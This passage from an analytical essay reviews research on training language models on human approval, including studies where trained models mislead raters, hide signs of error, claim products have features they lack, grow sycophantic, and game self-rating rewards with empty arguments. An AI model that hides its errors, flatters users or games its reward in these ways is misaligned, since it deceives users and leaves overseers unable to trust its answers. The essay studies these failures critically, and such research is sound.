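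Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, with four experiments and 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so a chatbot arguing against one was nearly always right. If the truth is easier to argue for, the chatbots arguing against the theories should have changed people's beliefs more than those arguing for them.

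On average, the chatbot changed people's beliefs by similar amounts whether it argued for a theory or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that lacked safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. With ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The difference between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant in either experiment. Participants in both experiments also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may have found the chatbot more agreeable when it supported a theory they already half believed.

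The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In the fourth experiment, people became much less willing to post in favour of a theory after hearing the case against it, while the case for it had little effect on what they would post. After a chatbot corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

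The lack of an average advantage is a bad sign for approval training. Costello and colleagues think that chatbots persuade mainly by presenting many apparent facts, which people cannot check during a conversation. A rater who cannot check them either may reward a wrong answer backed by many apparent facts as readily as a right one, which would raise h and f together. Raters with more time or knowledge could do better. Also, the chatbots in these experiments were told to take a side, while an assistant answering an ordinary question usually is not.

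The results were more encouraging in the third experiment, where the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it took. The share of plainly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Those arguments now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points. In 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, GPT-4o did not, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented the facts. When it did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than before.

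This suggests that true claims can have the advantage over false ones if developers reward accuracy as well as approval. Models already differed in this respect in the fourth experiment, which allowed the chatbots to invent evidence and told them to promote the theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly did so, and people's belief in the theories rose. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

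But an instruction to be accurate works best on claims the model can identify as false. GPT-4o could evidently identify many of the false claims it had been making about conspiracy theories. An assistant that has misread clause 14 of a lease may well give the same wrong answer, with the same argument, however firmly someone tells it to be accurate. A separate reward for accuracy would help in that case only if whoever gives the reward can spot the misreading.

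Accurate claims can mislead too. Under the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories somewhat, apparently by selecting suggestive facts and omitting context. Even in the quarter of those conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points. A reward that checks each claim separately would therefore accept an explanation with a false conclusion if every sentence in it were true.

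## Whether convincing explanations hide the signs of error

The case against rewarding convincing explanations is that raters mark down signs of error, so training removes those signs from wrong answers without correcting the answers. The argument fails if wrong answers don't look different from right ones, if readers ignore the difference, or if training corrects the answer along with the explanation.

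### How selection favors hidden faults

Suppose the assistant misreads the tenant's lease the same way every time, so it always tells her that she can leave on two months' notice. Only its explanation varies. Half the time it quotes clause 14, and a hurried rater notices with probability 0.6 that the clause gives this right only to the landlord. The other half of the time it argues that notice clauses bind both sides, and the rater notices the fault with probability 0.2. (These numbers are invented.)

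The rater now compares one explanation of each kind. If he notices a fault in only one of them, he picks the other. If he notices both faults or neither, he picks at random.

- He notices only the fault in the quotation: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.
- He notices only the fault in the argument: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.
- He notices both or neither: 0.44, which splits evenly.

The argument therefore wins 0.48 + 0.22 = 70% of the time. From many such comparisons, the reward model learns to score the argument about 0.85 higher than the quotation, because σ(0.85) is 0.7. The last step of training then shifts the assistant towards the higher score. With a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, this step at its optimum multiplies the odds of the argument by exp(0.85/β). If β is 0.25, even odds become about 30 to 1, and the assistant uses the argument 97% of the time. The answer is wrong every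 time both before and after training, but a user who notices faults at the same rates as the rater would catch the error 40% of the time before and 21% afterwards.

The rater was hurried but otherwise careful. He marked down every fault he noticed, so the faults that survived training were the ones he tended to miss. This happened because he noticed one fault at a rate of 0.6 and the other at a rate of 0.2. If he had noticed both equally often, training would have favored neither explanation.

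The example also assumes the assistant never reads the lease correctly. If it sometimes did, a rater who noticed a fault in the wrong answer would pick the right one, and training would make the assistant more accurate. So the danger is greatest on questions the model consistently gets wrong, because raters have no right answer to choose.

### Which signs readers act on

Hedges clearly affect how readers judge an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had three older language models explain their answers in wording that sounded sure, somewhat sure or not sure. With each step down in expressed confidence, the 179 people who read these explanations rated the answers less likely to be right. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned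 to its answer), people told right answers from wrong ones better than another group had with the models' ordinary explanations.

Raters mark down answers that hedge. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a Llama 3 model acting as judge chose GPT-4o's output over the weaker GPT-3.5's in 58.6% of comparisons. When the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4o's output, the figure fell to 22.8%. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters' choices were also biased against hedges. But phrases that stress certainty were slightly more common in the responses those raters rejected, and a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and emphatic ones only 0.82. Raters like these would push a model towards plain statements, which don't show readers how sure the model is.

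Readers also take a short explanation as a reason for doubt. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a random right answer as more likely to be correct than a random wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, where guessing would give 50%.

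In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) also studied contradictions and missing sources. Their 308 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose responses the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included an explanation, and half included links to sources, in every combination.

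Contradictions were the most reliable sign of error, appearing in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers and none of the twelve for right ones. One explanation gave Brazil more than two-thirds of South America's population, then listed 213 million people for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Most people therefore missed or disregarded the contradiction, even in a single short paragraph, but enough acted on it to lower the acceptance rate.

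Missing sources made people suspicious too. One participant called the absence of links "a red flag", and 29 said they had gone against Theta because it gave none. Sources helped most when people opened them. On questions where Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0% of the time when they clicked a link, 24.2% when they had links and ignored them, and 19.5% when Theta provided none. But 189 of the 308 never clicked on anything. (People chose for themselves whether to click, so the clickers may also have been more careful in general.)

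Awkward wording is a weaker sign of error with current models because, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, right and hallucinated responses can be equally fluent and confident. Agreeable wording doesn't always make people more credulous. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had people take a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help and found that they were less likely to fall for the chatbot's false answers when it was polite.

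Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each response justified its answer, which is close to what a rater does in approval training. Without sources, explanations for right answers scored 5.52 on average and explanations for wrong answers scored 5.51. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score explanations about three points higher than bare answers, but would not learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. With sources, the averages were 5.99 for right answers and 5.44 for wrong ones. Among wrong answers, a contradiction lowered the score from 5.59 to 5.13, so training on these participants' ratings would have taught a model to avoid contradictions.

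A model can avoid a contradiction by checking the figures and changing its answer, because 213 million is less than two-thirds of 430 million, or by keeping the answer and leaving out the figures. Raters who don't know the answer may reward hiding the mistake as much as correcting it, though only correcting it makes the model more accurate.

### Making explanations more persuasive

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of persuasiveness directly. They asked 320 people to make 20 judgments each with GPT-4o's help. Half judged whether secondary-school students had passed a course, and half judged whether people earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o was right about 67% to 69% of the time on the students and 72% to 76% on the incomes.

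One group of participants saw only the model's prediction. The other three groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. For the extremely persuasive explanations, the researchers told GPT-4o to use "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". In one, it wrote that any doubt about a student's success would be "a baseless attack on this student's evident potential". The three kinds of explanation were about equally long and supported the same predictions. After each judgment, participants learned whether they had been right.

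Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and judge less accurately, but accuracy did not change detectably. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The increase with the persuasive explanation was just short of statistical significance. With the extreme explanation, people followed the AI less than with the neutral one and took much longer to decide. The researchers suggest that people may have found the propaganda unconvincing. If so, its overblown style may have been a sign of error.

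Explanations led people to follow the AI more often but didn't improve their accuracy, even though the AI was usually right. To see why, the researchers looked at right and wrong predictions separately, an analysis they had not planned in advance. People given only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as it increased how often they followed right ones, and in some groups more. The researchers concluded that explanations had made people less discerning.

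That conclusion may be correct, but the unchanged accuracy is weak evidence for it. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and people follow 85% of its right predictions and 65% of its wrong ones, which makes their own accuracy 70%. If they become more willing to accept predictions but can still tell right from wrong ones equally well, then when they follow 90% of the right predictions, they will also follow about 74% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises to 70.9%. If they also become worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and follow 77% of the wrong ones, their accuracy stays at 70%. It would be hard to distinguish these two cases in an experiment with 80 people in each group.

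The result is still unfavorable to explanations. In a two-choice task, if people follow the AI more often and their accuracy stays the same, they accept one extra wrong prediction for every extra right one. This break-even ratio of 1 is far below the 6 or 7 in some other experiments. The same explanations would have done better with a more accurate AI.

Between 22% and 24% of people who saw either kind of persuasive explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with 30% of those who saw only its prediction and 31% of those who saw a neutral explanation. The difference was not statistically significant.

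### Lost discrimination or greater willingness

Kim and colleagues report separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers. These rates can be used to calculate d′, which measures how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and c, which is lower when people are more willing to accept answers.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
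|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers seemed more plausible than its right ones. Adding an explanation to a bare answer made people more willing to accept the answer and did not reduce their discrimination. If these rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, the break-even ratio would be about 22. Adding an explanation to a response that already had sources was less favorable, with a ratio of about 7, because it raised acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. Sources were the only addition that clearly improved discrimination.

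This is good evidence for the view that convincing explanations are harmless. It also shows that some of the signs people act on are poor guides to error. Twenty-eight participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, but the researchers had removed explanations from right and wrong answers alike, so a missing explanation was not a sign of error. Supplying an explanation therefore removed a bad reason to doubt the answer.

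Hedges can mislead readers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people hedge out of politeness as well as doubt, particularly when speaking to someone of higher status. An assistant that learns this habit might write "you might want to consider" before advice that is certainly right. If polite hedges are as common on right answers as on wrong ones, readers who mistake them for doubt will reject good advice, and training that removes these hedges will help those readers.

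However, adding an explanation to a bare answer doesn't test the selection argument. Kim and colleagues' comparison of contradictory explanations with consistent ones comes closest to testing it. If training had removed the contradictions from the three contradictory explanations but left the answers wrong, and people had then accepted those answers as often as the other wrong answers with explanations, acceptance of wrong answers with explanations would have risen from about 80% to about 83%. Acceptance of right answers would have stayed the same, because none of their explanations contained a contradiction. The change would only have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so its break-even ratio is zero. The size of this loss is uncertain, because the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

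The loss is small partly because most wrong answers in the experiment had no contradiction to begin with. Other studies suggest that readers see few signs of error. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot responses about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Right responses scored 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. In Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment, which used the models' ordinary explanations, people rated a random right answer as more likely to be correct than a random wrong one 59% to 60% of the time. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

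The gap between those two ranges means that the models had usable information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations mostly left it out. Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible causes. Approval training may have taught the models to write the detailed, confident explanations that people like. Or a model that has already committed to an answer may write whatever text fits it best, which would make explanations assertive even without any influence from raters. The experiment does not distinguish between the two. If the second is right, approval training may remove few signs of doubt because most would already be missing, but developers would still need some other reward to get models to express their doubt.

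When the wording matched the models' internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately but did not answer more of the questions correctly themselves. They agreed with the model in 82% of all responses. When they disagreed with it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better answer to replace it with. Someone who could look the question up would have gained more from the warning.

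In most of these studies the researchers told a model how to write, which can produce styles that approval training would not. A model told to write propaganda will do so even if readers find it ridiculous, but approval training would soon remove that style because raters would mark it down. So the lack of a clear rise in reliance with extreme persuasion in Marusich and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence about approval training. Their neutral explanations are closer to what approval training would produce, since GPT-4o was itself a product of that training and wrote them without any instruction to persuade. Those explanations produced the clearest rise in reliance.

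### Clarity as a reason to stop checking

The argument so far depends on readers looking for signs of error. *The seductions of clarity* (Nguyen, 2021) describes one reason they may stop. Nobody can investigate every question to the end, so people need a signal that they have investigated enough, and they use the feeling of clarity that normally comes with understanding. If something else produces that feeling, they stop before they have found the flaws.

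This adds a second way for a convincing explanation to hide an error. In the selection argument, training removes the sign of error from the text. On Nguyen's account, the sign can be available and still be missed, because a reader who already feels that the matter is clear stops looking for it. The tenant may not read Clause 14 even if it is one click away or quoted at the bottom of the assistant's reply.

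Nguyen is mainly concerned with manipulators who fake clarity on purpose, but approval training could have a similar effect without a manipulator. A rater who treats the feeling of clarity as a sign that he has checked enough will approve the explanations that give him that feeling soonest. Some of these will be clear because the model has explained a correct answer well, which is why the feeling is useful, but others will have left out the complication that made the answer wrong.

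Kim and colleagues' participants behaved much as this account predicts. After each response, they could write a follow-up question or say they were satisfied. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, they wrote a follow-up 65.3% of the time. When it added an explanation, they did so 27.6% of the time. The rate for right answers fell by a similar amount, from 71.4% to 28.2%. Some of the follow-ups to unexplained answers probably asked for reasons, which an explanation properly supplies. But the explanations left people about as satisfied with wrong answers as with right ones. When responses had both an explanation and sources, people were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up about a wrong answer (25.6%) as about a right one (12.7%).

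Feeling understood seems to have a similar effect. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three responses each person received broke an explicit requirement of the task. People who had answered the questions were more satisfied and felt that the responses fitted their needs better. They also spent less time reading the responses, asked for fewer changes and accepted more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones. Their general trust in the assistant did not change, so a survey of trust would have missed the effect.

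The assistant asked only about preferences, and each error broke a separate requirement, so its questions had no bearing on the errors. People were still more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about than in other parts. For example, a tenant whose assistant asks which month she hopes to move out could easily assume that it has also checked whether she is allowed to.

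Some errors leave no sign in the text, however carefully someone reads it. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people one response that broke a stated requirement and another that misreported a fact from its source. Six people found the broken requirement, which they could spot by comparing the response with their instructions. Only one found the false fact, which people could detect only by opening the source. Approval training can't remove signs of error that were never in the text, but a clear explanation can still make people less likely to open the source.

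Nguyen argues in later work that people cannot protect themselves by giving up such shortcuts, because the world is too large for anyone to check everything and they have to rely on quick reasoning and on one another. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when they worked with AI.

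## What training on approval has done to models

Most of the experiments so far compared explanations that a model wrote under different instructions. A smaller group of studies trained models on approval, then measured how often they won approval and how often they were right. These studies test an assumption behind the break-even ratio, that accuracy stays the same while explanations become more convincing.

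### People judging a model before and after training

Wen and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, it wrote a Python program. Both datasets include a way to check answers, so the researchers could measure correctness separately from approval.

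The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a task-specific reward model, which had learned from people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. They trained another with a general reward model, which had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. People in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers imitated a hurried tester by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests in the collection. This reward matched people's verdicts more closely than true correctness did.

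The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts. Readers had three minutes and could see the story, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Training | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | Change in overall approval | Change in share of mistaken verdicts |
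|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points | +15.6 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points | +7.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points | +14.4 points |

The paper's best-known results, increases of "24.1%" on QuALITY and "18.3%" on APPS, are in percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more wrong outputs in both cases. The researchers calculated these rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases don't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

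Accuracy barely changed, and the other figures give an estimate of what happened to acceptance of right answers, h. With accuracy p and acceptance of wrong answers f:

approval = ph + (1 − p)f

mistaken verdicts = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p(2h − 1). If p stays the same, the change in h is the change in approval minus the change in mistaken verdicts, all divided by 2p. The reading model was right about half the time, so acceptance of right answers rose by about 2 points with the general reward model and fell by about 10 with the task-specific one. In programming it hardly changed. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 250 questions per task.

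So the training hardly increased acceptance of right answers, which is the benefit that should justify convincing explanations. By the same arithmetic, f rose by about 17 points across all wrong answers with the general reward model. If the same changes occurred in a model that was right 90% of the time, the break-even ratio would be about 1. For the other two rows it would be zero or lower, so the training would not help whatever the stakes.

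Evaluators worked at least as hard after the models were trained, but the faults had become harder to find. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The reading model's arguments had sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, and training made them more consistent. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they could pass all of the evaluator's tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. The selection argument predicts this pattern.

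Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than with the other rewards. On the reading task, though, evaluators often said they were unsure, because the training had not improved the explanations. This result supports part of the case for rewarding convincing explanations.

### Whether the model could have known the answer

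Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally meant to build on this work. When they reran its code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they noticed that each trained reading model gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The code had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens before the model saw them. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and rated 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. Because the model saw so little of each story and the reward model saw none of it, training could make the answers more convincing but couldn't make them correct very often.

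The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll suggest that the token limit may have encouraged the dense, unreadable programs that evaluators struggled with.

They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and its scorer, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. This time accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

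To find out which change mattered, they cut the story again but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement had come from the full story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so that original pattern depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

The reanalysis didn't repeat the human study, the programming task, or the task-specific version of the reading task, which produced the 24.1-point increase. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They dispute only how much the original experiment shows about the size of the problem in ordinary training.

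Wen and colleagues reply that human raters have limited information too, which is a reasonable defense of the reward model. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about a fifth of a 5,000-token story in three minutes, so a hurried rater will often judge an argument without having read the relevant passage. The same reply is a much weaker defense of cutting the story shown to the model being trained, because a rater's lack of time is no reason to hide text from that model.

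The results for the human evaluators still hold. They had access to the whole story, yet they accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained. The experiment is therefore good evidence about questions that the model cannot answer and raters cannot check, but weak evidence about how common such questions are in ordinary training.

The rerun also does not show that the remaining errors were as easy to catch as before. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in the rerun, while acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original. Out of 1,000 answers, the number of wrong ones would fall from 510 to 280. People would accept about 197 of them, down from about 238, even though each wrong answer would be more likely to mislead someone.

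### An assistant that had the right answer

Wen and colleagues' reading model mostly lacked the information it needed. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants that had the information they needed. The assistant could see a table of each product's features, while the customer could see at most the price and had to ask about the rest. Llama-3.1-70B did the rating in place of people. It played the customer, decided whether to buy something, and chose which of two conversations it preferred. The training used 10,000 of these comparisons.

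The same group examined the trained assistants more closely in a second paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for the truth. The researchers varied the information in the assistant's table about the feature the customer wanted, and had another language model classify the assistant's claims.

| What the table said about the feature | Assistant claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
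|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions and measuring the probability it gave each answer. These estimates changed much less than its claims did, which means the model had stopped reporting the facts more than it had lost track of them.

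A claim, including one that the table gave no information, was accurate if it matched the table. When the three situations were equally common, the accuracy of the assistant's claims fell from 71% to 44%. But if the product had the feature in 90% of cases, and the other two situations split the rest evenly, the same behavior would raise accuracy from 85% to 90%. An assistant that learns to say yes scores higher wherever yes is usually the right answer, even as it becomes nearly useless for identifying the exceptions.

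Many of the misleading statements were literally true. An assistant might praise an investment fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risk. The researchers estimated the harm of such statements on a scale where a customer scores −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one. Before training, a misleading true statement lowered the customer's score by 0.49 on average. After training, the average drop was 0.89, and these statements had become more harmful than unsupported claims.

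The shop was an extreme case. Empty or misleading language increased much less when Liang and colleagues tested the trained models on a wider range of advice and on political questions. The researchers also used a model to label this language. In two human studies, its labels matched the majority's judgment 70% to 90% of the time, although people agreed little with one another.

*RLHS* also reports an experiment with 200 people. Half used an assistant trained on ratings that simulated raters gave as soon as each conversation ended. The other half used an assistant trained on ratings given after the simulated raters had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought really had the resolution they wanted. Right after the conversation, people rated the two assistants almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they learned whether the product met their needs,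 they rated the first assistant 2.65 and the second 3.71.

Users of the first assistant regretted their decision 64% of the time, compared with 23% for the second. Their average score was −0.16, worse than if they had bought nothing, while users of the second averaged 0.43. The scenarios were invented, so these figures are weak evidence of how often real shoppers would be misled. But they show that users' satisfaction at the end of a conversation does not always reveal whether an assistant is harmful or helpful, and that training on approval need not produce a harmful assistant if raters learn the outcome before they judge.

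### Rewarding only correct results

If a program checks a model's results and only correct ones are rewarded, there is no rater to mislead, but the model may still stop admitting its mistakes. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) gave a small model an arithmetic puzzle that involved combining four numbers to reach a target. They started from a version that had learned from examples to say when an attempt had failed. Then they trained it with a reward that depended only on solving the puzzle, and repeated the training 20 times.

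The 20 resulting models had similar ability, solving between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another set of runs, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects nothing but rounding, and the share still ranged from 19% to 85%.

Feng and colleagues think this happens because the reward doesn't depend on whether the model admits failure, so small accidents early in training can grow. They tested the idea with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should use the phrase, its frequency after training ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use it, 19 of the 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

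A model can lose its signs of error without approval training, so when it stops admitting failures after training that included human ratings, the ratings may not be the cause. In the shop, approval had a strong effect in one direction. With the reward for correct results, however, admissions fell only slightly on average, from 67.7% of failures to 62.8%, and they rose in ten runs and fell in the other ten.

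The study also shows why accuracy is a poor guide to how safely people can use a model. Two of these models could solve the same number of puzzles, while one admitted nine in ten of its failures and the other admitted one in four. Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior on failed attempts. The penalty made the smaller models solve fewer puzzles, although a larger model improved slightly.

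### When approval makes a model less accurate

Approval training made the reading model more accurate in the rerun, but it made the shopping assistant less accurate when the three situations were equally common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition that separates such cases. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.

Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Let r be the response's reward and β, as in the lease example, the strength of the penalty for drifting. At its optimum, training weights each response's original probability by w = exp(r/β). Sycophancy increases if and only if

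average over prompts of [ Cov(A, w) / E(w) ] > 0

The covariance Cov(A, w) is positive when agreeing responses tend to have larger weights than correcting ones, and E(w) is the average weight. Both are calculated over the responses the model would have given before training. For a single prompt, the condition is that agreeing responses have a higher average weight than correcting ones. If training is light, comparing their average rewards is enough.

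The size of the change also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it agreed 20% of the time, and agreeing responses have 1.5 times the weight of correcting ones, it will agree about 27% of the time after training. If it agreed 1% of the time, it will agree only about 1.5% of the time. A model that reliably gives the right answer whatever the user believes therefore loses little accuracy at this stage.

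The theorem applies to any feature of a response, so A can also stand for "the answer is wrong." Accuracy then falls exactly when wrong answers have more weight than right ones in this sense. The theorem does not guarantee that accuracy stays constant as approval rises.

Heavier training can reverse the effect of lighter training. Suppose every correcting response has a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, has a reward of 3. Correcting responses then have the higher average reward. With β = 2, the average weights are 1.65 for correcting responses and 1.35 for agreeing ones, so training reduces sycophancy. With β = 1, which lets the model drift further, the weights are 2.72 and 2.91, so training increases sycophancy, because the few persuasive falsehoods now have more total weight than all the clumsy ones.

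The rewards come from raters' choices, and Shapira and colleagues show that a strong dislike of agreement in a few cases can outweigh a mild preference for it in most. If the reward model can reproduce raters' choices exactly, agreement gets a higher reward on average when the average log-odds of raters preferring it are positive. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are then negative, so correction gets a higher reward on average. Raters who almost always catch a few errors can therefore make up for a mild general bias toward agreement.

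The researchers tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several new responses and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. A model that had gone through full approval training was more sycophantic overall than it was before the training.

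In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), a small model became much more accurate and then much less accurate under the same reward. The researchers trained the model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on grade-school mathematics and had it rate its own solutions by answering the question "Is the answer correct?" without access to the true answers. The reward increased with the probability the model gave to "Yes."

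At first, rewarding approval raised accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, almost as quickly as rewarding true correctness did. But when the researchers kept training, the reward continued to rise while accuracy collapsed. The early results alone would have been good but misleading evidence that rewarding approval is harmless. The later solutions were formulaic and had little to do with the problem. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others contained the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer."

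Adding raters did not solve the problem. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four different models, and accuracy still collapsed because the trained model found empty arguments that most of the four accepted. Giving the rater the true answer on 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. These were small models judging simple problems, and nobody tested whether the empty arguments would convince people, who would probably find many of them ridiculous. But human raters have blind spots too, and a developer who can't measure accuracy won't know when to stop training.

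Rising reward scores don't show that responses are getting better. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained reward models on human preferences after randomly swapping some of the labels, so that the rejected response counted as the chosen one. With half of them swapped, the labels carried no information about what people preferred. Picking the response with the highest reward was no better than picking at random, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the corrupted model's scores for the responses it picked kept rising as it chose from more candidates, and it gave higher scores to longer responses.

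A modest change in accuracy can matter more than the change in persuasiveness. In the running example of 1,000 answers, approval training raised their net value from 680 to 765 at a stakes ratio of 1, assuming accuracy stayed at 90%. A fall in accuracy to about 85% would cancel that gain. In the experiments here, accuracy rose or fell by much more than five points, so developers have to measure it again after approval training to know whether the training helped.

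## What changes as models become more accurate

Models become more accurate for many reasons besides approval training, such as larger scale and rewards for verified results. Greater accuracy leaves fewer errors for a convincing explanation to hide. A model with 99% accuracy gives 10 wrong answers in 1,000, compared with 100 for a model with 90% accuracy. The break-even ratio also rises with the odds that an answer is right.

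The maximum total harm is also lower. In the running example, people accepted 40 of the 100 wrong answers before training. A 99%-accurate model would make only 10 errors on the same number of questions, so even people who missed every error would accept only 10 wrong answers, unless they also began asking it far more questions. But to judge the training, we need to compare the same 99%-accurate model with and without it. If people would catch six of the ten errors without the training, then training that hides all ten adds six accepted errors and is worthwhile only if people gain enough in return.

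### When people already accept nearly everything

The earlier break-even ratio of 29.7 at 99% accuracy assumed that training would raise acceptance of right answers from 80% to 95%. People who have used a model this accurate for a while may have less to gain. Suppose they already accept 98% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and training raises these shares to 99% and 98%. In 1,000 answers, they accept 9.9 more right ones and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the break-even ratio is 5.5. That is about twice the ratio of 2.7 at 90% accuracy, although the higher odds of a right answer would alone have multiplied it by 11.

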